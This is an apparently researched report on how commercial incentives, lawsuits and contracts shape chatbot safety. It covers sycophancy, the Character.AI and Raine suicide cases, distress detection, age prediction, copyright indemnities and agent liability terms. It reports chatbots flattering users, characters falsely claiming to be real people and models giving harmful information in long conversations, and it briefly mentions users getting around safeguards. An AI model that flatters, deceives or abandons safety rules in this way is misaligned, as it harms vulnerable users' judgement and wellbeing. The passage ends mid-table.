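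Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Orders 'Code Red' at OpenAI as Google, Anthropic Narrows Lead* reports that OpenAI paused its advertising plans in December 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. But advertisements soon appeared on the free version and the cheaper Go plan, days before GPT-4o's retirement, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). There is no public evidence that the advertisements have made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but OpenAI did need the money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that the rate of subscriber cancellations remained a problem.

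The pull of engagement is stronger with companion features, because the company is selling the customer's attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI knew of the risks by 2020, when its researchers examined Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create artificial friends, and found users who said they depended on their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems and would soon allow erotic conversations for adults. Three months later the company was still working on an adult version of ChatGPT.

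OpenAI's competitors had already released chatbots with invented personalities. In July 2025, xAI gave Grok animated companions, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character. Meta offered chatbot characters on its social networks, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company's internal rules had allowed them to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see in most countries, which gave the company another use for long, personal conversations.

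Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of benefit. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst emotional and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab cautions that this was a correlation. Chatbots may not make people lonely; lonely people may use them more.

### Whether restraint pays

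OpenAI replies that it seeks "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI also warns in its rules for models, which Fortune quotes, that sycophancy "erodes trust". If that is right, flattery that wins a good rating today will lose the customer later, so a company that looks far enough ahead will limit it without outside pressure.

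The April backlash gives this argument some support, since many users found the flattery annoying. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers more precise evidence by separating three things people notice in a sycophantic chatbot. Obsequiousness, or grovelling praise, was associated with lower trust, with coefficients between −0.26 and −0.34. Excitement was associated with higher trust, at about 0.25, and uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. Users may therefore lose trust in a chatbot that grovels but not in one that agrees with them when they are wrong.

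Users may also fail to notice sycophancy. In an experiment reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with two chatbots. Most could not tell which was more sycophantic, and they rated both highly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them and a loss of trust in about 1.3%. Some users defended the behaviour as supportive.

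Longer studies can test whether flattery loses its appeal with time. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either talk with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks or use none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than users of the neutral one, and the gap grew. They also became less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Many subscriptions last much longer than three weeks, so people might still tire of flattery after a year.

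Companies could settle the question with their own records of who cancels and when, but they have not published them. Some of OpenAI's internal results have become public, though. The higher rate of daily return in its A/B test and the jump in daily use from training on user signals both suggest that flattery increases use, at least in the short run. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and propose that regulators require tests of behaviour before release. Their experiments do not test that conclusion directly, but they show that people reward answers that worsen their judgement.

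### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI has reduced sycophancy since the rollback. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* cites the company's own figures, in which GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers in under 6% of targeted tests, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI changed the model itself and kept the change after the protests over GPT-4o, although it later made its models warmer.

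Models released or measured in 2026 are still sycophantic, particularly on personal subjects. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of how people ask its model, Claude, for guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The study described these two subjects as exceptions. Most users cannot check an answer on either subject against facts, so they are unlikely to notice when the model is only agreeing with them.

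Naveed and Fain measured GPT-5.4-mini on published tests. On questions about language technology, the default model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, against 54.8% for the objective version. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions and supported a wrong or different one. The default model's accuracy was 59.6%, the objective version's 81.9% and the strongly sycophantic version's 8.7%. ChatGPT adds its own instructions to its models, so its users may see different rates. The objective version needed only a different system prompt, which takes a developer almost no effort to write, but participants rated it lowest for respect and satisfaction.

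## Lawsuits over deaths and the safety features that followed

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in August 2025 a couple in California sued OpenAI over their son's death. A jury could award the families far more than the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay. Each company announced safety measures, or plans for them, the day it was sued. But regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing the companies over these deaths, so the cause of each change is harder to identify than the cause of Bing's cap on turns.

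### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or roles such as therapist. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023 and grew attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn, and he died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the characters had sexualised conversations with him, and that many characters on the app insisted they were real people when asked. Setzer's therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. This account comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an early ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida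 based on Garcia's allegations, which were never tested at trial.

Character.AI announced protections for minors on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reported that they included stricter filtering for users under 18 and a pop-up directing users who typed certain words to a suicide prevention line. Such features take more than a day to build, so the company either expected the suit or was already worried about the problem. Futurism found that the pop-up rarely appeared, even when reporters told suicide-themed chatbots that they urgently intended to kill themselves, and that this had hardly changed weeks later.

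In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for users under 18, with tighter limits on romantic content. It also added a reminder after an hour of use and promised parental controls for the following year. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that the company stopped teenagers from editing a chatbot's replies to get around the limits.

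Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbots wrote and the public's right to read it. Courthouse News reports that they cited earlier suits blaming suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. The free speech argument is serious because a court that can punish a company for a chatbot's dark story might also punish a publisher for a novel. The lawyers also argued that the app was not a product, which would exempt it from strict liability, the rule that the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Character.AI wanted the court to reserve this rule for tangible goods.

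On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also let Garcia argue that Google had made a component of the product, a theory examined in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. If other courts accept that theory, a company that supplies the underlying model could be liable for a death involving someone else's app. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, but developers could no longer count on the free speech defence to end a case early.

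The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI said that from 25 November it would no longer let anyone under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about 10% of its 20 million users would have to leave. The company said it had acted on news reports and on feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Futurism pointed out that the company did not mention the lawsuits. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, declined to comment on them.

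The company's stated reasons are plausible. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began an inquiry into how chatbots affect children. The inquiry covers seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI (Fortune, 2025). The same month, Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and two senators announced a bill on them the day before the company's decision.

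However, Character.AI was still defending itself in court, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the ban may also protect it from further legal action. Garcia's suit had drawn much of the political attention, so the legal and political pressures were never fully separate.

To enforce the ban, Character.AI combined its own method of estimating age with tools from Persona, an identity-checking company, according to The Record. Lawyers for the families doubted that this would work and worried about cutting off dependent teenagers so suddenly. Watwe's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes one of them, Meetali Jain, who complained that the company had not explained what it would offer minors instead.

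Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026. The defendants settled four other cases too, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement meant no appeal court would review Conway's ruling.

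### OpenAI and the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in them. He had used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' approval.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms. These points could weaken the family's case considerably, but they do not fully answer it, because the family objects to what the chatbot told him on other occasions.

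On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to guide people towards help. It admitted that these safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so that ChatGPT might at first recommend a crisis line but much later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. It also admitted that its classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, sometimes underrated how serious a message was. OpenAI promised to introduce parental controls soon.

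OpenAI had begun some of this work before the suit. Three weeks earlier, it had introduced reminders to take a break and said it was developing tools to detect distress. A week after the suit, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said the company had begun building such features earlier in the year.

| Date | Change | Legal pressure on OpenAI | Other likely causes |
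|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Break reminders | No suit over a teenager's death yet | Press reports of users' delusions |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls | Raine suit, 26 August | Earlier plans; FTC inquiry; Senate hearing |
| October 2025 | New training on distress | Raine suit | Earlier plans; state laws |
| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction | Seven more suits in November 2025 | Planned adult content; state laws |
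| 7 May 2026 | Trusted Contact | Tumbler Ridge suits in April | A plan dating from August 2025 |
| 14 May 2026 | Safety notes carried between conversations | Tumbler Ridge suits in April | Publicity over the shooting |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit in June | Start of the school year |

State laws in New York and California, which took effect in November 2025 and January 2026, require operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its corporate restructuring, and in early September 2025 they wrote to the company about the deaths. Meta promised parental controls for its chatbot characters that October, although the best-known suits over deaths were against other companies. This suggests that political pressure on the whole industry partly explains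 the new safety features.

The Raine suit probably affected the timing of OpenAI's parental controls most. The company had planned the controls but announced no date, and it released them within five weeks of the filing. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory and be notified if the system detects acute distress. The controls work only if the teenager accepts the link, so they do little for parents who do not know their child uses ChatGPT.

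Trusted Contact extends a similar idea to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name a friend or relative, and the company may notify that person if its software and then trained reviewers detect a serious risk.

### How a safety feature can help and hurt in court

The families rely mainly on three legal theories. To prove a design defect, they usually try to show that the company could have built a safer product at reasonable cost, such as an app that checks ages or ends certain conversations. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company did not disclose a danger it knew about or should have known about. Parents might argue, for example, that OpenAI should have told them earlier that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. A negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could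 foresee, perhaps because it rushed its testing.

Under every legal theory, the family also has to show that the failure caused the death. This is often the hardest part to prove because a suicide rarely has a single cause. OpenAI disputes causation by pointing to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

A new safety feature helps a company in future lawsuits because fewer people may come to harm and its lawyers can present the feature as evidence of care. But a family whose child died before the feature was added can ask why the company did not add it sooner. OpenAI said it began building family features earlier in 2025. This supports the view that the Raines did not force the company to act, but it also suggests that OpenAI could have acted before they sued.

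American courts have long worried that companies would be slower to make repairs if plaintiffs could use those repairs against them. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, though they may admit it to show that the repair was feasible if the company denies this. California gives companies less protection, because its highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability. Families suing in San Francisco may therefore be able to use OpenAI's new safety features as evidence against it on their design claims.

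The company still has good reason to add the features, because once a lawsuit has publicised a danger, a developer that does nothing will find it much harder to argue that a later death was unforeseeable.

### Detecting distress

OpenAI changed both the model and the filters around it to handle users' distress. Staff wrote guides, with clinicians' advice, that describe warning signs and what good and bad answers look like. Clinicians also wrote ideal answers and rated the model's answers, and OpenAI used the guides to train and test the model. Separate software checks for signs of acute distress and can pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which takes longer to answer and, in OpenAI's tests, follows safety rules more consistently.

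The company reported its results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They compare the GPT-5 of August 2025 with the version it released that October:

| Subject | Acceptable answers on a hard test, August version | October version | Estimated fall in unsatisfactory answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 65% |
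| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | About 80% |

On the suicide test, unsatisfactory answers fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI chose conversations likely to cause failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of any such score. OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests itself, and the tests measure the quality of answers but not what happened to the people who received them.

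OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.35 million people a week, based on the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026.

Because such conversations are a tiny share of the total, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 15 of 10,000 users are at risk, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 13 or 14 people who are at risk and 100 who are not. That many false alarms is acceptable if ChatGPT only displays a crisis line, but much less so if it alerts a parent or the police. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

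OpenAI took longer to address the weakness in long conversations. In October 2025 it reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes about earlier warning signs, which a model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. Safe responses in cases of suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many answers still fail. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes about a person's state of mind or intentions.

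### Estimating age

ChatGPT estimates a user's age from the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. If ChatGPT estimates that the user is under 18, or cannot tell, it applies teen protections, which limit content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play. An adult misclassified as a minor can verify their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an identity-verification company.

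ChatGPT's age-detection system has mistaken minors for adults and adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teen version and did not want to hand over personal information to get out.

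Unless OpenAI improves the software, it can place fewer adults in the teen version only by missing more teenagers, and vice versa. Its commercial incentives are mixed. It shows no advertisements in the teen version, so it may lose revenue on each adult placed there by mistake. A missed teenager costs it nothing unless something goes wrong, but the lawsuits make that outcome more expensive.

OpenAI had another commercial reason to estimate ages. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the launch came as the company prepared to allow adult content, which it could hardly do without a way to exclude children. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed allowing adult content, according to The Decoder, partly because minors would find ways around the checks. In March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult content indefinitely but kept age prediction, so adult content cannot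 have been the only reason.

In August 2026 OpenAI built on its age-prediction system with a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) says that this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules limit some of the behaviour that makes companion chatbots attractive. OpenAI also began publishing results from tests designed for under-18s. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) cautions that the protections still have limits, including those of age prediction.

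### Later suits against OpenAI

Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that, by September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over psychological harm, injury or death. A Californian court had already combined some of the mental health cases into one proceeding. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two for adults who say that ChatGPT led them into psychosis. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

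Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Its suit combines legal liability with political pressure, since the plaintiff is a state government.

The largest group of suits concerns people who may never have used ChatGPT. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Months earlier, OpenAI had considered warning the police about the attacker's violent conversations with ChatGPT. Its leaders decided not to and closed the account, but the attacker opened another. Victims and their families filed seven suits in April and 30 more in September, accusing OpenAI of assisting the attacker and failing to alert the police.

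This harm falls on outsiders, so OpenAI would not lose money over it through cancelled subscriptions or unhappy business customers. American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. One exception is in California, which since 1976 has required therapists to take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. Developers would have a strong reason to monitor conversations and report more of them if courts placed a similar duty on them, but they would also report many people who meant no harm.

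OpenAI already allowed its reviewers to refer imminent threats to the police, so the dispute is partly over how it used that power. The notes it introduced in May 2026, a month after the first Tumbler Ridge suits, also cover threats to others. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses to such threats across separate conversations improved by 52%. The company did not mention the shooting or the suits when it announced the notes. They may be of little use when a banned user opens a new account, as the attacker did.

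## Copyright indemnities, liability caps and usage policies

When a business builds a product on another company's model, the contract between them largely decides who pays if something goes wrong. The largest developers promise to pay if a copyright owner sues their customer over text the model generated, often only if the customer keeps certain safeguards on. They make no such promise about false advice or harmful actions.

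### Microsoft's copyright commitment

In 2022 Microsoft faced a class action over GitHub Copilot, its coding tool, and business customers had reason to fear that copyright owners would sue them too. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against such suits and pay any judgment or settlement, provided they had used its guardrails and filters (InfoQ, 2023). Microsoft then extended the promise to its Azure OpenAI Service, which companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, and said it was responding to customers' concerns about liability.

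By the end of the year, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic offered similar protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. No law required this, so competition for business customers is the most likely cause. JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report* reports that Microsoft made its promise after a White House initiative on AI. That initiative may also have contributed.

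TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* notes that the commitment applies only to paid versions of Copilot and excludes trademark claims. A company that uses Copilot to design a logo and accidentally produces one close to a registered trademark therefore has to defend itself.

Customers can't alter the safety systems in Microsoft's own Copilots, so they have little to configure. Azure OpenAI customers can, and Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, as it stood in April 2026, lists what they must do to keep their protection:

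- The product's system prompt must tell the model not to infringe copyright.
- The customer must test the product for copying of other people's content, deal with any significant copying that persists, and keep a report of the results.
- A product that writes text freely must have two filters switched on and set to block. One detects protected text, and the other detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.
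- A product that writes code needs the jailbreak filter and a filter for protected code. The code filter may label a match instead of blocking it, but the customer must then obey the licence it cites.

Image generators have no requirements beyond the system prompt and the tests. Since May 2024, Microsoft has also restricted a faster setting that shows users an answer before the filter has finished checking it. If the filter later flags the text as protected, Microsoft will not cover that text. Customers normally get six months to meet a new requirement, but requirements for a new model or feature can apply from its launch.

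Contracts rarely lead to safety measures this directly. An engineer who wants to switch off a filter because it slows the chatbot down now has to persuade the company's lawyers to give up the indemnity. The jailbreak filter also protects against more than copyright infringement, since the same tricks that make a model recite a novel can make it give dangerous instructions.

However, a customer has to prove compliance only when it asks Microsoft to defend a claim, so a company that thinks a lawsuit unlikely may skip the tests. None of the requirements concerns accuracy, so a chatbot could meet them all and still invent a refund policy.

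### Terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon

The other large suppliers make similar promises. The table is based on OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and the May 2025 version of its services agreement, Google Cloud's July 2026 service terms, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The Amazon entries come from the May 2026 service terms of AWS, its cloud computing arm, and the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June. Google's general liability cap comes from SaaSGuard (2026), an automated summary of Google's terms.

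| Supplier | Claims covered | Main conditions | Main exclusions | Cap on supplier's liability | Who answers for false or harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output infringes intellectual property | Use the citation, filter and safety features | Modified or combined output; trademarks; test versions | 12 months' payments; none on output indemnity | Customer |
| Google Cloud | Unmodified output or training data infringes | Paid, listed service; leave filters and citations on | Use after a complaint; trademarks | 12 months' fees | Customer |
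| Anthropic | Paid use, training data or output infringes | Follow the contract and usage policy | Modifications; combinations; customer's own data; trademarks | 12 months' fees; none on indemnities | Customer, who must also warn users |
| AWS | Output of Amazon's own AI services infringes | Enable filters; follow instructions; keep records | Other companies' models; trademarks | 12 months' fees; none on output indemnity | Customer |

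The copyright indemnities from OpenAI, Google, AWS and Anthropic all exclude copying that the customer knew or should have known about. All but Anthropic's also exclude cases where the customer ignored or switched off the available filters, so Anthropic's indemnity gives customers less reason to install a filter.

OpenAI's indemnity does not cover output that the customer has used "in combination with products or services" from elsewhere. Almost every chatbot a company builds combines output in this way, so a strict reading would leave little protected. OpenAI probably does not intend that, since it offers the indemnity to customers who build such products. Anthropic's wording is safer for customers because it removes protection only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

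Smaller suppliers tend to offer less. The statistics website State of AI cites March 2025 figures from the contract analysts TermScout and Stanford University's CodeX centre. Only 33% of AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, while 88% capped their liability. Just 17% of AI contracts included a warranty that the product would work as documented.

No widely reported court case appears to have tested one of these output indemnities, perhaps because copyright owners prefer to sue the developers, who have more money than most of their customers. Disputes between suppliers and customers may also go unreported, since both OpenAI and Anthropic send them to private arbitration.

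### Usage policies as contract terms

AI suppliers write their usage policies into their contracts with customers. If a customer breaks Anthropic's policy, Anthropic can suspend the customer's access and refuse to indemnify the customer for claims that arise from the breach. The customer also has to defend Anthropic, and pay any judgment, if someone sues Anthropic over the forbidden use.

Some rules forbid a use outright. Google Cloud does not let customers use its generative AI for clinical purposes or in a service that people under 18 are likely to use, so a start-up that used it to build a homework helper for 15-year-olds would breach the terms. AWS bars police from using its face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to help find missing people. This rule protects people who are not Amazon's customers, the suspects whom the software might misidentify.

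Other rules require human review or disclosure. Banks that use Google's tool for detecting money laundering must have trained staff investigate what it finds. OpenAI tells clinicians who use its healthcare product not to rely mainly on the product's output. It also requires customers who generate synthetic voices to disclose that the speech is artificial. Anthropic's customers must decide where human review is appropriate, and must tell their users to check factual statements independently.

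Suppliers monitor compliance with some of these rules. AWS may run automated abuse detection on Bedrock, its service for renting models, and Google may record prompts for review if its software detects a possible violation. Monitoring can catch requests for malware, but a supplier can hardly tell from a prompt whether a bank employee will read the answer before the bank's customer does. A rule that requires human review can therefore shift responsibility to the business using the model even if nobody reviews the answers.

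Companies can also pass an AI supplier's warnings on to their own customers without making the product more accurate. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* found Anthropic's warning about factual errors, almost word for word, in three software agreements that other companies had written for their customers. Customers with enough bargaining power may refuse a supplier's rules, as the Pentagon did when it objected to Anthropic's limits on military use.

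### A bank's chatbot under these terms

Suppose a bank pays $300,000 a year for a model and builds a customer service chatbot on it. The chatbot reproduces several paragraphs from a subscription newsletter about investing, and the publisher sues the bank. Defending the case costs $400,000, and the court awards the publisher $500,000.

If the bank used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft pays the whole $900,000, provided the bank can produce its system prompt and test report and show that both text filters were set to block. If the bank had set the protected-text filter to label matches instead of blocking them, the bank pays everything itself. Under OpenAI's, Google's or AWS's terms, the outcome would also depend on whether the bank had used the available filters.

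Who should pay also depends on how the newsletter got into the answer. If the model memorised it in training, the developer is the natural party to pay. Grounding makes the chatbot more accurate but moves some of the copyright risk to the bank, because a grounded chatbot copies from documents the bank supplies. All four sets of terms in the table exclude claims that stem from material the customer had no right to use, so the bank would probably lose its protection if an employee had uploaded the newsletter without permission.

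In a separate incident, the chatbot wrongly tells customers that they can close a fixed-term savings account early without a penalty. Two thousand customers close their accounts and lose $400 each, or $800,000 in total. They claim the money from the bank, as a passenger did from Air Canada. The indemnities don't cover these claims because no intellectual property is involved.

The bank could try to recover the money from the developer, but OpenAI's agreement makes the customer solely responsible for checking that answers are accurate, and Anthropic and AWS supply their services "as is", without promising that they are free of errors. Even if the bank proved a breach of contract, the cap would normally limit its damages to the previous year's fees, so it would recover at most $300,000 and still lose $500,000. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but an ordinary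 false answer is unlikely to qualify as either.

The bank's customers never signed the developer's contract, so they could sue the developer directly. The bank might then have to pay for the developer's defence as well as its own. AWS requires this of business customers for any claim about their use of its services, and OpenAI requires it for any claim related to their application. Anthropic's business customers have to cover only claims related to the data they put in or to forbidden uses. That may not include claims over an ordinary wrong answer, though a lawyer could argue that every answer relates to some input.

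The developer could therefore lose $900,000 over a copied newsletter, but only the bank's future business over the false advice. Its contracts give it a strong reason to stop the model from reproducing copyrighted text and a much weaker reason to make its answers accurate.

### Agents' actions

Since 2025, suppliers have been adding terms for agents that mostly make the customer responsible. Google Cloud added its first terms on agentic services on 8 April 2025, according to its log of changes. Its customers are now solely responsible for what an agent does, what systems it can reach and how closely people supervise it. Google also specifies that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", so its indemnity for output does not cover them. Google extended its usage restrictions to agents in October 2026 and required customers to indemnify it for breaches involving agents, according to ConductAtlas,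 which tracks changes to companies' terms.

ConductAtlas' *Provision record* dates OpenAI's equivalent clause to 30 September 2026. The clause makes users responsible for the actions of OpenAI's autonomous agents, called "dots", including any purchases they make. AWS likewise makes customers solely responsible for payments that agents make through its preview payment service.

In August 2026 AWS made one change in customers' favour by adding its DevOps Agent and Security Agent to the services it indemnifies (ConductAtlas, *Change record*, 2026). The indemnity protects customers only if the agents' output infringes someone's intellectual property, so it does not apply if an agent deletes a database while fixing a fault.

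Under these clauses, OpenAI requires users to set limits and provide oversight suited to the task, and AWS suggests having a person approve payments where appropriate. But the clauses are vaguer than Microsoft's list of filters, and customers who follow them get no indemnity in return. If the bank's agent sends $50,000 to the wrong account, the bank bears the loss whether or not an employee approved the transfer. This gives the bank a reason to supervise the agent, but the developer has little financial reason to make supervision easier.

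### Whether the right party pays

There is a good argument for this division of responsibility. The bank chooses its chatbot's documents and decides whether staff check the answers, so it should pay when it gets those things wrong. It is reasonable for the developer to pay when the model reproduces training data, because the developer chose that data. The conditions about filters also limit the moral hazard that an unlimited indemnity would create.

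The argument is weaker for faults inside the model. A bank can give its chatbot the right policy page, but it cannot retrain a model that gives wrong answers from it. The supplier's terms may also stop the bank from looking for some problems. Google Cloud forbids customers to use prompts to discover training data, and AWS forbids them to reproduce it. Both companies have trade secrets to protect, but a customer who wants to know how much copyrighted text a model has memorised must rely on what the supplier tells it.

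Large customers can negotiate better terms or hire people to test the product, but small ones usually have to accept the standard contract. OpenAI's terms for merchants who supply product listings limit OpenAI's liability to $1,000 and require the merchants to indemnify it. A small company may also buy its chatbot from an intermediary that does not pass on the developer's protection. IPsoft, a software supplier, does not cover infringement claims over AI output and tells customers to check all output themselves.

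Suppliers can also withdraw an indemnity when it becomes expensive. The Biggish's *AWS drops patent indemnification for media codecs, pushes liability to customers* reports that in February 2026 AWS stopped protecting users of six media services against patent claims over audio and video formats, after failing to agree on licence fees with the patent holders. AWS can change its customer agreement by posting a new version. By contrast, under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement with business customers, OpenAI may not materially reduce the output indemnity without the customer's written consent.

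## What business customers ask for, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Before a large company signs terms like these, its security, legal and purchasing staff usually question the supplier and ask for proof. Most of their questions are about how the supplier stores data and protects its computers rather than what the model does.

### Questionnaires, certificates and public tenders

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a widely used standard questionnaire for cloud suppliers, with 261 questions on subjects such as encryption, staff access and backups. In July 2025 the alliance added a framework of 243 controls for AI, with its own questionnaire. American universities use a similar form, HECVAT, which gained AI questions the same year.

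Many buyers also want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant describes a supplier's controls and gives an opinion on them. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Security is the only compulsory subject, though suppliers can add others, such as privacy. A developer can get a clean report for a chatbot that invents refund policies, because the accountant does not have to test its answers.

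ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, deals more directly with the model. To be certified, a company must assign responsibility for its AI systems and assess their effects on individuals and society. But auditors certify how the company manages AI, not the product, so two certified companies can sell models that differ greatly in reliability. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

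Governments write their demands into tenders and contracts. US federal purchasing rules from April 2025 require agencies to stop suppliers from training public models on the agencies' private data without consent. Guidance issued that December, after an order from President Trump against "woke AI", requires agencies to include terms on truthful and politically neutral answers in their contracts for language models. It is one of the few purchasing rules about how the model itself behaves, and it came from a political dispute over bias. In Europe, public bodies can copy template clauses on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity into their AI contracts, but they don't have to.

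| Demand | What a buyer might ask | Usual evidence | A figure in model reports? |
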